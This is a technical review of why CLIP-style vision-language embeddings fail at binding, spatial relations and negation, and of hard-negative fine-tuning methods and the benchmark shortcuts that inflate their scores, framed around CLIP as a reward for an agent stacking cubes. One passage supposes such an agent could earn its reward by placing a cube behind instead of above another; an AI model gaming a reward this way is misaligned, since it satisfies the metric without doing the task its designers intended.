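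*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) gives further reason to doubt untrained directions. It used cosines, nearest neighbours and the main directions of local variation to test whether the relative layout of image embeddings shows how attributes combine. For CLIP, all three methods scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing.

A designer can use both repairs. If A makes both images pass the swap test, subtracting the swapped caption's score ranks the correct arrangement first, as it did without A. Koishigarina and colleagues did not train an agent on LABCLIP's score, with or without this subtraction.

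### Two impossibility proofs

Two theoretical papers argue that the problem is cosine similarity itself, whatever the encoders have learned. Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, sets the stricter standard, requiring an image to have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with every true description and exactly −1 with every false one, including descriptions built with "and", "or" and "not".

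No embeddings can give every true caption a cosine of 1 and every false caption a cosine of -1, even for just two photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and -1 means that they point in opposite directions. "A cat or a dog" is true of both photographs, so both must point the same way as that caption, and therefore as each other. "A cat" is true of the first photograph but false of the second, so it would have to point both the same way as them and the opposite way, which is impossible.

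Brody leaves open what happens if the cosines need only be close to 1 and −1. The same chain shows that small tolerances are also impossible. Suppose true captions lie within an angle θ of the image, and false ones within θ of the opposite direction. Going from "a cat" to the cat photograph, then to "a cat or a dog", then to the dog photograph takes three steps of at most θ each. But "a cat" must be at least 180° − θ from the dog photograph, so θ must be at least 45°, which corresponds to a cosine of at most 0.71. True captions in CLIP have cosines of about 0.3, far outside the range the proof excludes, and a swap test doesn't require fixed cosine values.

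Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, ask for something closer to that. They imagine perfect encoders, free to put every image and text at the best point on a sphere, and set four conditions:

- **Content.** An image matches captions that name its objects better than captions that name absent ones. Images of the same object in different colours or places are closer together than images of different objects.
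- **Binding.** A red car is closer to "red" than a black car is. A red car with a black ball has a different embedding from a black car with a red ball.
- **Space.** Moving an object or changing a relation changes the embedding, and images that share a relation are closer than images that don't.
- **Negation.** "Not a chair" matches a picture of a chair worse than any other caption does. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are closer to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are, because many pictures fit both negated captions.

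Kang and colleagues argue that a space which meets the first condition can't meet any of the others. For binding, they begin with an image of two objects and look for the point that maximises its cosines with those two objects minus its cosines with all the rest. In many dimensions the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out, so the best point is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length 1. Next, they treat colouring an object as a small step in the direction of the colour word. Adding the coloured objects together gives

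$$(1-\delta)(\text{car}+\text{ball}) + p\,\text{red} + q\,\text{black}$$

where δ, p and q are numbers that set the sizes of the steps. The sum is the same whichever object is red. It is the word-counting encoder again, this time as the supposed optimum.

The proof for space uses three images. The first shares an object's location with the second and a spatial relation with the third. Two quantities would both have to be positive, which is impossible because one is always the negative of the other. For negation, the best place for "not a chair" is directly opposite "chair". Reversing both "chair" and "penguin" leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the negated captions can't be closer together than the plain ones.

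Kang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning CLIP or re-projecting its embeddings can't supply the missing properties. But LABCLIP re-projects the embeddings and reaches 0.95 on CLEVR, so one side must be making a false assumption.

### Which assumption fails

The first condition requires only that an image match the objects in it better than absent ones, and a whole region of points satisfies this. The proof replaces that condition with one where the match must be as high as possible, which selects a single point from the region.

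A small construction shows that embeddings can preserve both content and binding. Let u be the shared point for the two car-and-ball scenes, and let e be a unit vector perpendicular to the embeddings of every single object and colour. One scene and its full caption are placed at u + 0.1e, the other scene and its caption at u − 0.1e, and all four vectors are scaled to length 1. Each image's cosines with single words shrink by the same half a per cent, so their order doesn't change. Each image now has a cosine of 1 with its own caption and 0.98 with the swapped one, so the embeddings pass the swap test.

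Kang and colleagues tested whether random noise would restore binding and found that the cosine between the two scenes stayed close to 1. Their condition, however, requires only that the cosine be below 1. A probe or a matrix can use even a small difference if it is consistent from scene to scene.

Uselis and colleagues responded to the claim of a conflict by measuring how CLIP embeddings are built. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red lion", by averaging over the scenes that contain it. Sums of two such vectors accounted for up to 84% of the variation in image embeddings on PUG:SPARE, and for 92% of the variation in text embeddings of synthetic captions. So the first step of Kang and colleagues' proof is roughly true of CLIP, but the second is only partly true. If the vector for "red lion" were just "red" plus "lion", sums of colour and animal vectors should do equally well,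 but they accounted for only 71% of the variation for images and 84% for text.

CLIP's embeddings are closer to a bag of objects than to a bag of words, because they record which colour belongs to which animal as well as which colours and animals are present. After Uselis and colleagues subtracted the colour and animal vectors, a probe could still identify the objects in 85% of images and 99% of texts. Subtracting the object vectors cut this to 1% and 4%.

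They also trained pairs of encoders from scratch on symbolic scenes of one or two objects, using 512-dimensional embeddings compared by cosine similarity. The batches included swapped objects as false answers. The largest experiment had 125,000 possible objects. Once training covered 40% of them, the encoders ranked the true objects above swapped ones almost perfectly in scenes containing only unseen objects, and they still recognised single attributes. A version trained on pictures of coloured squares gave similar results. These scenes are very simple, but the results refute the claim that embeddings compared by cosine cannot both recognise content and record which attributes belong to which object.

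### New pairs, relations and negation

CLIP itself does not generalise like those encoders. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict its embeddings from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene. For unseen objects, the best predictions contained the right attributes at least 97% of the time, but the right objects only 17% of the time for images and 21% for text. Apparently one can't work out CLIP's embedding of a brown cube from its embeddings of other brown things and other cubes.

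That would explain LABCLIP's worst result. When Koishigarina and colleagues withheld certain pairs, such as "brown cube", from training, accuracy was 1.29%, compared with 94.3% when every pair appeared in training. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) likewise describes the gains of LABCLIP and similar methods as brittle on unseen compositions. A designer who wants to reward a new object in a new colour will therefore probably need training images of that pair.

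The two stacks of cubes are even harder to tell apart, because both contain one red cube and one blue cube. A pure bag of objects can't distinguish them, even if it binds every colour correctly. The image embedding may hold some trace of the arrangement. When Uselis and colleagues used a single vector per object regardless of its place in the pair, the explained variation in PUG:SPARE images fell from 84% to 75%. But the cubes also share a shape, which makes the problem worse. Uselis and colleagues edited CLEVR embeddings by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, then checked whether the nearest real scene was the intended one. It was in every case when the two objects in the scene had nothing in common, but in only 38% of cases when they shared a colour or a shape.

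LABCLIP's spatial results support the same conclusion. On What'sUp, a benchmark of spatial relations where guessing scores 25%, CLIP scored 31%, and so did LABCLIP after training on swapped nouns and adjectives. When Koishigarina and colleagues instead trained the matrix A on half of the spatial data, it scored 54% on the other half. So a matrix can recover some spatial information from the embeddings, but training on swapped nouns and adjectives doesn't teach it to.

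They did not study negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes CLIP's trouble with negation to both its single-vector geometry and the scarcity of negated captions in its training data, and looks for a direction in the existing embedding space that expresses "not". *SpaceVLM* (2025) represents negation with regions instead. Images of dogs cluster tightly enough for one cosine threshold to separate them from the rest, so "not a dog" can mean everything beyond that threshold. Kang and colleagues' proof assumes that a negated caption is a single point, so it doesn't rule out this approach.

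### Matching patches to words

Kang and colleagues' repair compares many vectors from the image and the text instead of one from each. Besides its summary vector, CLIP's image encoder produces a vector for each of 196 patches of the image, and the text encoder produces one for each token, a word or part of a word. The method computes the cosine of every token with every patch. The resulting grid of numbers, the dense cosine similarity map, preserves word order along one side and position in the image along the other. Rows for words like "above" and "not" contain little useful information, so the method replaces them with fixed random patterns, one for each meaning. A small two-layer convolutional network, trained on about 20,000 examples while CLIP stays frozen, then turns the grid into a score.

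| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Dense map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind (binding) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Natural Colors Dataset (binding) | 50.0 | 63.1 | 95.7 |
| ARO attributes (binding) | 50.0 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| What'sUp (space) | 25.0 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| COCO (space) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| Visual Genome (space) | 50.0 | 51.5 | 67.0 |
| NegBench, COCO (negation) | 25.0 | 41.5 | 48.6 |
| NegBench, VOC (negation) | 25.0 | 37.9 | 49.0 |

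The biggest gains are in spatial relations, where LABCLIP is weakest. The fixed patterns account for much of this. In a version trained on synthetic images, removing them lowered the What'sUp score from 62.6% to 48.6%. Flower classification accuracy fell from 67.7% to 43.7%. Long natural captions remain difficult. Even with a language model to simplify the wording, the method scored only 63.8% on SugarCrepe's object swaps, against 60.2% for CLIP.

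The map contains only positions in the flat image, so Kang and colleagues gave "above" and "behind" the same pattern. In a stacking task, an agent rewarded for "a red cube above a blue cube" could presumably earn that reward by putting the red cube behind the blue one.

To check their proof, Kang and colleagues trained an ordinary network to score pairs of whole embeddings, and it got 25.4% on What'sUp. LABCLIP got 54%, so whole embeddings can do better. The most likely reason for the difference is that Koishigarina and colleagues trained LABCLIP on part of What'sUp, while Kang and colleagues trained their network on images of another kind.

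Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*. Each item in their benchmark has two synthetic scenes and two captions that differ by a swap, and a model must match them correctly in both directions. Random scores would succeed on 16.7% of items. CLIP succeeded on 1.4%, probably because it tends to prefer the same caption for both images. Miranda and colleagues then used COCO photographs to train a small transformer on top of the frozen encoders. For CLIP, the transformer scored 1.2% with whole embeddings as input and 15.1% with patches and tokens. For Perception Encoder, a newer contrastive model that started at 8.5%, the scores were 1.9% and 30.0%. Local information transfers far better, though CLIP still does no better than random.

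They also tried a method that needs no training. They cut each image into crops and each caption into phrases such as "black cat", and counted the full caption as one more phrase. They then took the cosine similarity between each phrase and its best-matching crop, and averaged these similarities. CLIP's score rose to 24.9% overall and to 76.5% for colour swaps, but only to 4.7% for size swaps. With the two stacks of cubes, "a red cube" and "a blue cube" would each match a crop well in either image, so only the full caption could help distinguish the stacks.

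## Fine-tuning on hard-negative captions: method and gains

LABCLIP and the dense map change how CLIP's embeddings produce a score without retraining its encoders. An older repair retrains the encoders on the false captions that random batches almost never contain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced it in 2022, alongside their bag-of-words argument, and called the retrained model NegCLIP. Later methods generate the false captions differently and add terms to the loss, but keep most of the design.

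### From a caption to its false twin

NegCLIP fine-tunes CLIP on COCO's captioned photographs. The language-processing program spaCy labels the part of speech of each word in a caption, and a script then swaps two elements of the same kind: nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases, or noun phrases of at least three words. This produces up to five false versions of each caption, and each training pass uses one of them, picked at random. Captions with nothing to swap are left out.

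Swapping the adjectives in "a red cube on a blue cube" gives "a blue cube on a red cube", the hard negative that CLIP's training lacked. Swapping the noun phrases also produces this negative. Swapping the nouns returns the original caption, because both are "cube". Unless these unchanged captions are filtered out, training will penalize the model for matching a true caption.

A batch of B images now comes with 2B captions, half of them false, so the table of cosines grows from B × B to B × 2B. Writing t⁻ for a false caption, the image-to-caption loss for image i becomes

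$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)+\sum_{j}\exp(v_i\cdot t^-_j/\tau)}$$

Only the last sum is new. The caption-to-image half of the loss is unchanged because a false caption has no matching image.

Every image's caption now appears in the batch alongside a second caption with the same words in a different order, so an encoder that ignores word order incurs a loss of at least ln 2 when matching each image to its caption. That adds about 0.35 to the average loss, roughly 8,000 times as much as a single pair of such captions would add in one of CLIP's original batches.

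Once the true caption scores slightly higher than the hard negative, widening the gap further reduces the loss very little. Suppose the temperature is 0.01 and the hard negative is the only other caption that scores close to the true one. If both have a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the image, the loss is 0.69. If the true caption's similarity rises to 0.31 and the hard negative's falls to 0.29, the loss drops to 0.13. With a gap of 0.05, it is below 0.01.

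NegCLIP also adds similar images to the batch. Before training, it uses CLIP to find each COCO image's three nearest neighbours. For each image in a batch, it then adds one of these neighbours, along with the neighbour's true and false captions. If COCO contained a photograph of a blue cube on a red cube, it would probably be among our image's neighbours. But most photographs have no such counterpart, and NegCLIP doesn't create any.

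The false captions themselves train the model only to choose between captions, but a reward is used to choose between images. Hard negatives therefore combine well with baseline projection onto the swapped caption, which needs a model that already passes the swap test.

### What the caption tests ask

ARO, the benchmark that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published with NegCLIP, has four parts. The relation part has 23,937 cases built from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Each case shows a crop around two objects and offers two captions, such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". This part excludes relations that hold both ways, like "next to". The attribute part has 28,748 cases in which the captions swap two adjectives. Guessing gives 50% on both parts, and CLIP gets 59% on relations and 62% on attributes.

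ARO's other two parts test word order, using captions from COCO and from Flickr30k, another photograph collection. The model has to pick the original caption out of five, where the other four are scrambled versions such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". CLIP scores 46% on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, compared with 20% for guessing. However, a model could score well by picking the most fluent caption, without using the image.

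SugarCrepe (2023) makes it much harder to pick the true caption from the text alone, because its false captions read naturally. It pairs each true caption of a COCO image with a false one that adds, replaces or swaps something. For "a red cube on a blue cube", an addition might be "a red cube and a cup on a blue cube", a replacement "a red ball on a blue cube", and a swap "a blue cube on a red cube". Guessing gives 50%, and Zhang, Awal and Agrawal (2023), in *Contrasting intra-modal and ranking cross-modal hard negatives to enhance visio-linguistic compositional understanding*, list scores of 49% to 50% for two text-only models and about 99% for people. CLIP gets 80% on replacements and 73% on additions but only 63% on swaps. A high score on SugarCrepe is better evidence that a model matches words to the image than a high score on ARO's word-order parts. However, several of the retrained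 models also learned from COCO, and Peleg and colleagues warn that this may leak knowledge into the test.

Each of Winoground's 400 items has two images and two captions made of the same words. An item is correct on the text score if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. It is correct on the image score if each caption scores higher with its own image, and on the group score if it meets both conditions. Random scoring would get 25% on text, 25% on image and 16.7% on group, while CLIP gets 31.2%, 11.0% and 8.7%. Of the results in these benchmarks, a high image score would come closest to evidence of a good reward, but a low one is harder to interpret because some items also depend on common sense or on small, blurred objects. Zhang and colleagues left Winoground out of their evaluation for this reason.

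Newer and larger contrastive models still have this problem. Perception Encoder beat CLIP on Miranda and colleagues' two-way matching test but still scored below chance. Zhang and colleagues tested much larger versions of CLIP, including one trained on two billion pairs, on the VL-CheckList benchmark. None beat their own retrained model, which is the size of a small CLIP.

### NegCLIP's gains, relation by relation

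Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a control model on the same photographs without hard negatives. This control separates the effect of the false captions and similar images from the effect of more training on COCO.

| ARO test | Guessing | CLIP | Plain fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Word order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 36 | 86 |
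| Word order, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 50 | 91 |

Most of the improvement comes from the hard negatives. Plain fine-tuning makes the model worse at recognising the original word order, which fits the argument that the ordinary loss does little to penalise ignoring word order. Attributes improve the least, by nine points, three of which come from plain fine-tuning.

The relation score is an equally weighted average over 48 relations, and it hides a lot of variation among them. Here are the results for four pairs of opposites.

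| Relation | Cases | CLIP | Plain fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 58 | 86 |
| under | 132 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| above | 269 | 48 | 54 | 60 |
| below | 209 | 56 | 48 | 46 |
| in front of | 588 | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| behind | 574 | 56 | 34 | 29 |
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

These figures are much less encouraging than the headline result for someone who wants to reward stacking. A model that had learned to see which object is higher should improve on both "on" and "under", but NegCLIP gains 34 points on "on" and loses 21 on "under". The same happens with "in front of" and "behind", and NegCLIP ends up far below chance on one of them. A preference for captions that name the more prominent object first would produce this pattern. It would favor "the dog is in front of the tree" when that is true and "the dog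 is behind the tree" when that is false. Such a preference would not help with two cubes of equal size.

Accuracy on left and right doesn't improve at all, although these relations make up almost two thirds of the spatial cases. CLIP scores 56% and NegCLIP 66% when each spatial relation has equal weight, but they would score about 50% and 55% if each case did. Accuracy on verbs rises much more, from 61% to 86%. However, many of the verb captions make sense in only one order, such as "the person rides the horse". Separate control tests are needed to determine whether such gains depend on the image at all.

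### Better false captions and extra losses

Zhang and colleagues trained CE-CLIP with four false captions for each true one. One false caption swaps two nouns. To make the other three, they masked an adjective, a verb or a noun and used a language model to fill the gap, so "wooden chair" might become "plastic chair".

It also adds two terms to NegCLIP's loss. The first pushes the embeddings of the false captions away from that of the true caption. This should raise the ceiling that Lo proved for the margin between two captions. The second is a ranking loss. With S for the cosine divided by the temperature, T for the true caption of image I, and T_k for a false caption of type k, it is

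$$\max\bigl(0,\ S(I,T_k)-S(I,T)+m_k\bigr)$$

The penalty disappears once the true caption leads by the margin m_k. Each type of false caption has its own margin, equal to the average lead in the previous training step, so the requirement becomes stricter as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues cap the margin at 10, which corresponds to a cosine gap of 0.10 at a temperature of 0.01. They needed the cap because the margin rose sharply for captions with exchanged nouns, which are often ungrammatical or absurd and therefore easy to reject.

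Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* that filling gaps has a different weakness, because the new caption may still be true. For example, a cat eating food may well be eating hot food. Their method, DeGLA, instead uses a large language model to generate about two million false captions, guided by hand-picked examples of five kinds of change: reordering the whole sentence, swapping nouns, swapping adjectives, replacing nouns and replacing adjectives.

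One term in DeGLA's loss compares the true caption only with its own false versions, so that the rest of the batch can't dilute the comparison. Another term separates true and false captions within the text encoder. A third, self-distillation, keeps the embeddings close to those of a slowly updated copy of the model to limit forgetting.

To make false captions, CLIC, by Peleg and colleagues, puts two random images side by side, joins the first sentences of their captions, and swaps a word in one sentence with a word in the other. A cube picture next to a dog picture might give "A black cube on a blue cube. A red dog on the grass." The two words must belong to the same word class, which can be any class, including prepositions and numbers. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of images, and the method doesn't need a language model to write the false captions.

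Each joined image also gets four true captions, two of which differ only in sentence order. One loss term pulls the embeddings of these two together, so that the model doesn't treat every reordering as an error. Every other training step uses ordinary single images. CLIC retrains only the text encoder. It swaps words between the captions of two unrelated images, so the model learns which word belongs to which scene, but the swaps never produce "a blue cube on a red cube" from our caption.

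The next table compares the methods, all applied to small CLIP models. The ARO figures come from Hu and colleagues, and the Winoground figures from Peleg and colleagues. The SugarCrepe figures come from Zhang and colleagues, except those for DeGLA and CLIC, which come from the teams that built them. The CLIC column is for the version trained on the RedCaps dataset.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP | CE-CLIP | CLIC | DeGLA |
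|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50 | 59.2 | 80.4 | 83.9 | – | 81.6 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 62.9 | 70.5 | 76.4 | – | 74.3 |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 20 | 48.4 | 86.9 | 80.9 | – | 93.8 |
| ARO, word order (Flickr30k) | 20 | 59.1 | 90.5 | 83.7 | – | 94.7 |
| SugarCrepe, added detail | 50 | 72.7 | 85.8 | 92.9 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced word | 50 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 90.5 |
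| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 50 | 62.7 | 75.3 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Winoground, text | 25 | 31.2 | 30.2 | – | 32.2 | – |
| Winoground, image | 25 | 11.0 | 11.0 | – | 12.2 | – |
| Winoground, group | 16.7 | 8.7 | 8.0 | – | 10.7 | – |

Scores improve most on word order, by up to 45 points. Among the SugarCrepe tests, the largest gains are on added details, especially added attributes, where DeGLA raises the score from 68% to 96%. Gains are smallest for replaced objects, from 91% to 94.5%, but only because CLIP already detected most of them. Attributes are a more serious weakness, since all three models with ARO results still get about a quarter or more of the attribute cases wrong.

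Of these tests, swaps are the most similar to the two stacks. CLIP scores 61% on object swaps and 64% on attribute swaps, while DeGLA scores 82% on both. CE-CLIP does slightly worse than NegCLIP on object swaps, 73% against 75%, perhaps because three of its four kinds of false caption replace a word instead of moving one. Gains of this size may not require retraining the encoders, since LABCLIP got 74% on swaps overall by training one matrix.

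Adding false captions raises scores more than the extra loss terms do. In a version of CE-CLIP trained on more data, adding false captions to the standard loss raised the average of four benchmark scores from 64.6% to 75.4%, and the two new loss terms raised it to 79.0%. For DeGLA, false captions raised the ARO average from 57.4% to 80.8%, and the two terms that separate captions raised it to 86.2%. Adding self-distillation barely changed it, to 86.1%.

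Gains are smaller when the test looks less like the training data. On VL-CheckList, which combines several datasets, CE-CLIP's average rose from 69.2% to 75.1%. On the benchmark's spatial relations, CLIP scored 53.8%, NegCLIP 57.1% and CE-CLIP 65.0%. These spatial scores are probably a better guide than ARO's 80% or more to what a designer could expect with stacked cubes.

Peleg and colleagues judge CLIC mainly by SugarCrepe++, a stricter benchmark that adds a second true caption in different words. Both true captions must outscore the false one, which would happen a third of the time with random scores. On swaps, CLIP scores 45.7%, NegCLIP 56.4% and CLIC 61.5%, although CLIC trails NegCLIP on the ordinary SugarCrepe swaps.

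These methods can also damage the model's ability to recognise objects. Hu and colleagues tested zero-shot classification on eleven datasets. CLIP's average accuracy was 61.0%, NegCLIP's 58.1%, DeGLA's 58.7% and CE-CLIP's 45.7%. But when they trained a classifier on CE-CLIP's image embeddings, its accuracy was three points lower than with CLIP's. The image embeddings therefore keep most of the information needed to recognise objects, and the damage is mainly to how well they match the captions. A cosine reward depends on that match, so CE-CLIP might give an agent a better signal about which cube is on top but a worse one about whether there are any cubes.

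### Choosing between images

Winoground's image score holds the caption fixed and compares images, as a reward does. NegCLIP scores 11.0%, the same as CLIP, and CLIC's best version, trained on COCO, scores 13.5%. All three are well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that one image of a pair often scores higher with both captions. Subtracting the other caption's score would cancel that advantage. But the subtraction is guaranteed to rank the images correctly only where the text score already counts the item as right, and training on hard negatives has barely changed the text score.

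False captions can't provide direct practice at choosing between two similar images. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RePair*, add such practice by building examples from the model's own retrieval errors. Given the caption of a picture of someone playing chess alone, for instance, the model may rank a picture of several players highly. The method then works as follows:

1. A language model checks that the retrieved picture really is wrong for the caption, and that the caption fits its own picture.
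2. It writes an instruction for the smallest edit that would make the wrong picture right, such as removing the other players.
3. An image generator makes three edited versions, and the method keeps the one closest to the wrong picture.
4. Training groups similar images and captions into sets of three matching pairs. Each image has to find its caption among the three, and each caption its image.

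The same procedure, with a language model as editor, corrects captions that the vision-language model wrongly retrieves for an image. People checked 800 of the edited examples and accepted 95.5% of the caption edits and 89.5% of the image edits as valid contrasts. Some image edits had redrawn the whole scene.

On a subset of COCO, RePair ranked the right image first for 46.1% of captions, compared with 44.2% after plain fine-tuning. The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues built the examples from random items instead of errors. On ARO, RePair also improved on plain fine-tuning by about two points, scoring 64.8% versus 62.6% on attributes, 53.0% versus 51.6% on relations, and 27.5% versus 25.4% on COCO word order.

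RePair beats NegCLIP in these comparisons, but the result is somewhat suspect. Liu and colleagues retrained NegCLIP on 29,000 images, about a quarter of COCO, and it scored 49.3% on relations and 26.7% on COCO word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported 81% and 86%, and Zhang and Hu and their colleagues give figures for NegCLIP that agree with those higher scores. Counting all relation cases equally might explain part of the gap on relations, because left and right would then dominate, but it can't explain the gap on word order. Either the recipe needs much more data, or the retraining differed in some other way.

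The errors RePair learns from may limit what it can teach about arrangement. Among the wrongly retrieved images, 48% had a wrong object and only 16% had a wrong relation. In a collection of varied photographs, a model seldom has to distinguish two arrangements of the same objects, so it makes few such errors to learn from. CLIP's original training also had too few pairs that differed only in arrangement, which caused the problem in the first place. Errors from the stacking task would be more useful, since they would include the wrong stack.

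Giakoumoglou and colleagues (October 2026) create false examples in the embedding space, without writing new captions or generating new images. They mix the embeddings of two similar but wrong captions or add noise to one, and do the same with images. They trained small models from scratch and measured retrieval and classification. In one setting, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 10.4% to 11.0%. In another, the share of Flickr30k images for which the model ranked a right caption first rose from 53.6% to 55.1%. Models can do nearly as well on such retrieval tests when the captions' words are shuffled, so these gains are not evidence of greater compositional sensitivity.

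## Do the hard-negative gains survive control tests?

Training on false captions can teach a model to check how a scene is arranged. It can also teach the model what false captions tend to sound like, or to give any altered caption a low score. All three would raise scores on ARO and SugarCrepe, but only the first would help an agent build the right stack.

### Picking the true caption without the image

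The older benchmarks used scripts to generate most of their false captions, and many came out absurd. A reader can reject ARO's "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well two text-only models could identify the false captions. One was Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other was a grammar checker. Choosing the caption with the higher plausibility or grammar score beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks.

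They built SugarCrepe to remove this shortcut:

1. ChatGPT writes the false captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical.
2. People discard any that are in fact true of the image.
3. For each remaining pair, Vera and the grammar checker score both captions. The two gaps between true and false caption place the pair on a plane, which a grid divides into cells.
4. Each cell keeps only as many pairs as its mirror image on the other side of the origin. If 300 pairs favour the true caption by certain margins and 80 favour the false one by the same margins, 80 of each remain.

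After this, the two text models do no better than guessing. Hsieh and colleagues also wrote old-style false captions for COCO photographs to compare the same models on both kinds of caption.

| False captions | CLIP | Plain fine-tuning | NegCLIP | NegCLIP's lead over plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-style swaps | 71.6 | 68.8 | 94.4 | 25.5 |
| SugarCrepe swaps | 63.3 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 4.5 |
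| Old-style replacements | 75.7 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 8.7 |
| SugarCrepe replacements | 80.8 | 84.8 | 85.4 | 0.6 |
| SugarCrepe additions | 75.1 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 1.7 |

Most of the gain from hard negatives disappears in control tests. NegCLIP leads CLIP by 12 points on SugarCrepe's swaps, but nearly two thirds of that lead comes from further training on COCO photographs. The clearest example of a shortcut is a model that Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned on false captions containing "no" or "not". It scored 99.5% on old-style captions containing those words, compared with 61.2% for a model given plain fine-tuning, but did no better than that model on SugarCrepe's swaps.

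SugarCrepe has a milder form of the same weakness, because filtering against two text models protects it only against those two. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested other models in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. The grammar checker used for filtering averaged 52.7%, but two other models from the same family averaged about 68%. A captioning model fine-tuned on COCO averaged 82.4% without the images, higher than CLIP's 72.9% with them.

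Length explains part of this. Other things equal, a language model assigns a lower total probability to a longer caption, so a text-only Llama model gets 92.0% on added objects largely by choosing the shorter caption. Swaps barely change the length, but the blind captioner still gets 78% on swapped attributes and 74% on swapped objects. NegCLIP gets 75% on both. In *BiVLC*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) found another shortcut. A classifier they trained to tell human captions from generated ones picked SugarCrepe's true caption 75% of the time, two points below CLIP.

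These results make a score of 75% on swaps weak evidence that NegCLIP uses the image, though they don't prove that it ignores the image. Scores on VL-CheckList are also weak evidence, since Udandarao and colleagues got 79.2% from a blind captioner and 71.6% from CLIP.

What would a text-only gain do for a reward? One can work this out from the cosine. Let m be the average image embedding, and write each image embedding as s = m + d. The score of caption t is then

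$$s\cdot t = m\cdot t + d\cdot t$$

The term m·t is the same for every image, so it measures how high the caption scores in general. Training can raise it for natural captions and lower it for odd ones, which improves results on caption tests. But a reward compares images under one goal caption g, so m·g is constant, and any part of a benchmark gain that comes from this term doesn't affect which stack scores higher. The term wouldn't help with the cube captions anyway, since "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" are equally natural.

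### True captions in different words

A model could also learn to give a low score to any caption that looks altered. Detecting this requires hard positives, which are slightly altered captions that are still true.

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, wrote them for 56,191 cases from two existing benchmarks, each of which already had a true and a false caption. With the hard positives this makes 112,382 altered captions. The cases come in two groups:

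- **Synonyms (27,443 cases, from VL-CheckList).** Kamath and colleagues chose replacements by hand for 14 common relations and 24 common attributes. For "cutting board next to pan", the false caption has "far from" and the hard positive has "near".
- **Reorderings (28,748 cases, from ARO).** For "the crouched cat and the open door", the false caption is "the open cat and the crouched door". The hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat".

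The usual accuracy counts a case as correct if the original caption outscores the false one. The stricter accuracy requires the hard positive, which is also a true caption, to outscore the false one too. Brittleness is the share of cases in which one true caption scores above the false caption and the other scores below it. Random scores would give 50% on the usual accuracy, 33.3% on the stricter one and 33.3% brittleness. People scored at least 97% on both accuracies and showed no brittleness.

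Kamath and colleagues tested seven published models fine-tuned on hard negatives. The table includes three of them: NegCLIP; SVLC, trained on captions with one word or phrase replaced; and DAC-LLM, which adds several captions that a language model wrote for each image. The next two rows show models they trained themselves.

| Model | Synonyms: usual | Synonyms: strict | Synonyms: brittleness | Reorderings: usual | Reorderings: strict | Reorderings: brittleness |
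|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 | 72.4 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 74.3 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 22.9 |

DAC-LLM stands out on synonyms, where its usual accuracy is 26 points above CLIP's but its strict accuracy is only 2 points above. Its accuracy drops 38.7 points from the usual measure to the strict one, compared with 14.9 for CLIP. Across the seven published models, the drop averages 24.4 points on synonyms and 12.5 on reorderings.

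Random scores would also lose 16.7 points, so a fairer comparison takes only the cases where the original caption beats the false one and measures how often the hard positive also beats the false one. On synonyms, this share is 76% for both CLIP and NegCLIP, but 58% for SVLC and 56% for DAC-LLM, below the 67% that random scores would give. On reorderings, it is between 80% and 85% for every model in the table, whether or not the model was trained with hard negatives. The damage is therefore severe only on synonyms, and only for SVLC and DAC-LLM, the two models trained mainly on replaced words. The figures give much less reason to think that NegCLIP has become oversensitive.

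One photograph shows what goes wrong. The hard-negative model here is a version of DAC.

| Caption | CLIP | After hard-negative training | After training with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
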